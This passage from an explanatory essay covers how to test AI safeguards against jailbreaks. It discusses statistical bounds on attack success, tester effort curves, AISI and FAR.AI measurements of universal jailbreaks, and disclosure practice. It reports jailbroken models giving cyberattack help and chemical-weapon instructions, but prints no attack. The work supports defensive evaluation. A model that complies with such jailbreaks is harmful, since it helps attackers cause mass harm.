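Imagine that none of 300 attempts in the static test succeeds. If each attempt has probability p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no successes in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

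(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. So

p ≈ 3/n

For 300 attempts, the bound is about 1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

The bound is much weaker if the attempts aren't independent. For example, the testers might have made only 10 attack images and tried each with 30 requests. If an image tends to work with nearly all requests or almost none, the test effectively has only 10 trials. The exact formula then gives an upper bound of 26% on the share of such images that would work.

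The bound also applies only to attacks from the same source, such as other items picked at random from the same collection. An adaptive attacker instead uses each response to move towards inputs that work, including kinds that the collection lacks. Thirty thousand attempts from the collection would lower the bound to 0.01%, but it still wouldn't apply to this attacker.

One way to account for adaptive attackers is to count each team of testers as a single trial. If 10 teams recruited independently from the same pool all fail within 40 hours, the upper bound on the share of similar teams that would succeed is again 26%. Lowering the bound to 5% would take 59 teams and 2,360 hours. Even 5% isn't very reassuring for a public service, because if 200 equally skilled people tried, up to about 10 would be expected to succeed, and one of them could publish the method.

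The company can infer more from a few teams' results if the teams are clearly more skilled than the attackers it expects. Clymer and colleagues rely on this by hiring testers with proven skill and comparing them with novices who have less than $30,000 to spend. The inference then depends on a judgement about skill, which the company can't check with the rule of three.

### Success plotted against effort

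A single percentage doesn't show how hard the testers had to work. The table shows how many of 100 requests the best tester in each group got the service to answer. The company needs different people for the last two columns, since testers can't forget a design they have seen.

| Hours of work | Published attacks, unchanged | Redesigned attacks, design withheld | Redesigned attacks, design disclosed |
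|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| 40 | 0 | 4 | 14 |
| 80 | 0 | 12 | 16 |

The company's claim fails, because a tester who knew the design got 14 answers in 40 hours and the limit was 5. The service would have scored perfectly on the static test. It would also have passed a test that withheld the design, although by 80 hours the uninformed testers had nearly caught up. In this example, keeping the design secret delays an attacker by about a week of working time.

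AISI measures effort in a similar way. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two models released six months apart. For each, an expert looked for a universal jailbreak (a method that works across many harmful requests), in this case for biology requests. Breaking the first model took 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness, while breaking the second took more than seven hours and required a new attack. The attacks then worked on 98% and 89% of requests, so success rates alone would have made the two models look almost equally weak.

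The effort needed to break a defence also varies with the type of harmful request. On one model, AISI needed 5 hours for a universal jailbreak on biological misuse but only 10 minutes for another kind of harmful request. The hypothetical company should therefore draw a separate curve for each category of harm it claims to prevent.

Money is another possible measure. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models reliably. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the test. Withstanding one test doesn't mean that no attack exists. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) mentions a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

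### From a curve to a decision

The curve doesn't tell the company whether to launch. Clymer and colleagues connect the two by estimating how far the safeguards slow attackers down. Let Q be the number of requests an attacker would make per day without safeguards, and E(r) the extra time needed to get r requests past them. Then

p_with(r/Q + E(r)) = p_without(r/Q)

where each p is the chance of causing large-scale harm after a given time, with or without the safeguards. An attacker who needs 60 answers and makes 3 requests a day would take 20 days. If getting past the safeguards adds 30 days, the attacker reaches the same point after 50.

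The benefit of the safeguards depends on how many attackers would give up. Suppose there are 10 serious attempts a year, and an attacker has a 10% chance of success after getting all 60 answers and no chance before then. If 90% of attackers would persist for the 20 days needed without safeguards, but only 30% for the 50 days needed with them, the safeguards cut the expected number of successes from 0.9 to 0.3 a year. The developer then subtracts the harm expected if the assistant didn't exist and compares the remainder with a limit it set in advance.

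A published universal jailbreak would undo most of this, because other attackers could copy it and E(r) would fall to almost nothing. Clymer's team simulated this with example figures and found that risk took three months to pass the limit, so they give the developer one month to fix the safeguards or restrict access. They call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, and warn that the approach is hard to justify where a few requests could cause serious harm.

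The household-products service may be such a case. A single answer could tell someone which two cleaners produce a toxic gas, so neither 30 extra days nor a month to respond would help much. But many product labels already carry that warning, so the service may add little risk by answering that request. The company should use the model only for harms that need sustained help, and set a stricter limit for answers that are dangerous on their own and hard to find elsewhere.

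### Where official guidance stops short

AISI published a more general procedure in February 2025. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps for developers:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, including which attackers they must stop.
2. Describe the safeguards.
3. Gather evidence that they work, using outside parties to collect or assess some of it.
4. Plan regular reassessments.
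5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are enough.

The hypothetical company's procedure fits these steps, but so would a much weaker one. AISI's outline lists static tests, attacks by people and automated attacks as possible evidence, but doesn't require attackers to know the design. Clymer and colleagues go further, but their rule bases what testers know on what the developer expects attackers to know. A developer who believed that its guard would stay secret could therefore follow the rule with uninformed testers, which Kerckhoffs's standard wouldn't allow.

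Vassilev and colleagues are firmer about adaptation. They write that defences "need to be evaluated against strong adaptive attacks", and that researchers who propose a defence should try to break it themselves. Their categories are less helpful, because they place adaptive attacks under white-box access and describe black-box attackers as having little or no knowledge of the system. A customer with an ordinary account who has read a full description of the guard fits neither category well. Their grey-box category could include this customer, but its examples concern knowledge of a model's architecture, weights or training data rather than of its defences.

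The gap is wider for images. Clymer and colleagues let testers submit any input, which would include pictures if the assistant accepted them, but they set no separate requirement for image attacks. AISI's outline doesn't mention images. Vassilev and colleagues discuss models that combine several kinds of input. They report that an attack can succeed by changing only one kind, and that researchers have built efficient attacks on several kinds at once. They conclude that defences designed only for changes to one kind are unlikely to be robust. Training a model on attacks may also require too much computation as the number of combinations grows.

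This supports testing pictures and questions together. But their discussion of these models is about perturbations, so it doesn't cover an unaltered picture and an ordinary question that are harmful only in combination. The company itself would have to add the matched requests and the test of the full upload process.

Vassilev and colleagues also explain why testing can't rule out every attack, citing a theoretical result that if a model has any chance of an unwanted behaviour, some prompt can trigger it. They argue that testing is still useful because closing off many attacks may make the rest harder than most attackers are willing to attempt. They deliberately don't recommend how much risk to accept, and their guidance is voluntary.

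### Retesting after a change

Changing the guard threshold, image size, system prompt or weights produces a different system from the one tested. New ways round safeguards can also emerge after a test, and AISI treats their discovery as a reason to test again.

The company can't run the full procedure for every update, so it could test in stages. It would first replay every attack that has ever succeeded, which takes minutes. If one works, the update has reopened an old weakness. If none does, the company has learned little, because a replay is a static test. It would then give a tester who knows what changed a day to adapt the old attacks. A major change, such as a new VLM, would require the full procedure.

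Clymer and colleagues would keep testers working throughout the service's life and let them search the internet for new jailbreaks or buy them. Another way to continue testing is to reward outsiders who report attacks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AISI have suggested that such reward programmes could help, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*.

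### Who can afford it

Six testers working 40 hours each at $150 an hour would cost the company $36,000. A second round after it fixes the weaknesses would bring the total to $72,000, not counting the pay of the specialists who write the requests and read the answers. The 59 teams needed for the 5% bound would cost $354,000 even with one person in each. A leading AI developer could easily pay for this, but a small firm that rents a VLM and adds a public guard probably couldn't.

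Finding a weakness often takes much less time and money than gathering good evidence that none remains. The attacks that took AISI 10 minutes, or that FAR.AI estimated would cost under $300, were enough to show that a defence had failed. A small firm can therefore afford a day with one skilled tester, and should report the test as one day's work by one person. Developers of public guards could also test each guard thoroughly once and share the results with its users, though each firm would still have to test its own combination of guard, VLM and image processing.

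### Telling testers the design without publishing it

The review of SKIPJACK showed that outside experts can examine a design while it stays secret, but AI developers have more to protect. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists seven kinds of risk from giving testers access, including theft of the model, accidental exposure and stolen login details. Google funded the work, which draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. The paper matches six types of access with the risks each creates, and recommends familiar precautions such as giving people only the access they need, for a limited time.

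Both precautions could weaken the test if applied carelessly. If one tester learns only about the VLM and another only about the guard, neither can easily design an attack that gets past both. If access ends with the first report, nobody who knows the design can retest the next version. The company could instead give every tester the full written design under a confidentiality agreement and tightly control access to the weights. White-box testers could run their calculations on the company's computers without being able to copy the models. The company could suspend access between tests and restore it for the same people.

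### Reporting attacks that others could copy

The company can publish the claim, what the testers knew, how many hours they worked, the curves, the false refusals and the versions they tested. None of this requires printing an attack image or a harmful answer. AISI likewise suggests sharing the full justification with relevant outside parties and publishing a redacted version.

But confidentiality agreements can hide too much. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that OpenAI and Anthropic run reward programmes for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but participants can't discuss their findings without permission. Anthropic's rules apply even to jailbreaks it has already fixed. The developers also grade the severity of reports themselves, often by unpublished criteria, although they have an interest in playing down successful attacks.

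Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential but let researchers describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed. They would also let researchers notify governments and other developers whose models have the same weakness. In the longer term, they want an independent body to grade reports and coordinate fixes, much as the CERT Coordination Center has done for software since 1988. Gleave has a professional interest in such arrangements because he runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, but the problem is real. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to the company now called SpaceXAI, with evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

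Piao, Li and Woods (2025) found in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* that 36% of 264 AI vendors offered no way to report a vulnerability, and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI.

A waiting period works best if the developer can use it to fix the weakness. Google has argued that jailbreaks require long-term work across several disciplines, while Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of attacks after a few examples. Both may be right about different jailbreaks, but Kim and colleagues' retrained models show that a fix can fail once attackers adapt. If testers can still get through after a fix, the developer should withhold the attack method, publicly report that the claim failed, and restrict image uploads or the affected topics until it has a defence that passes.
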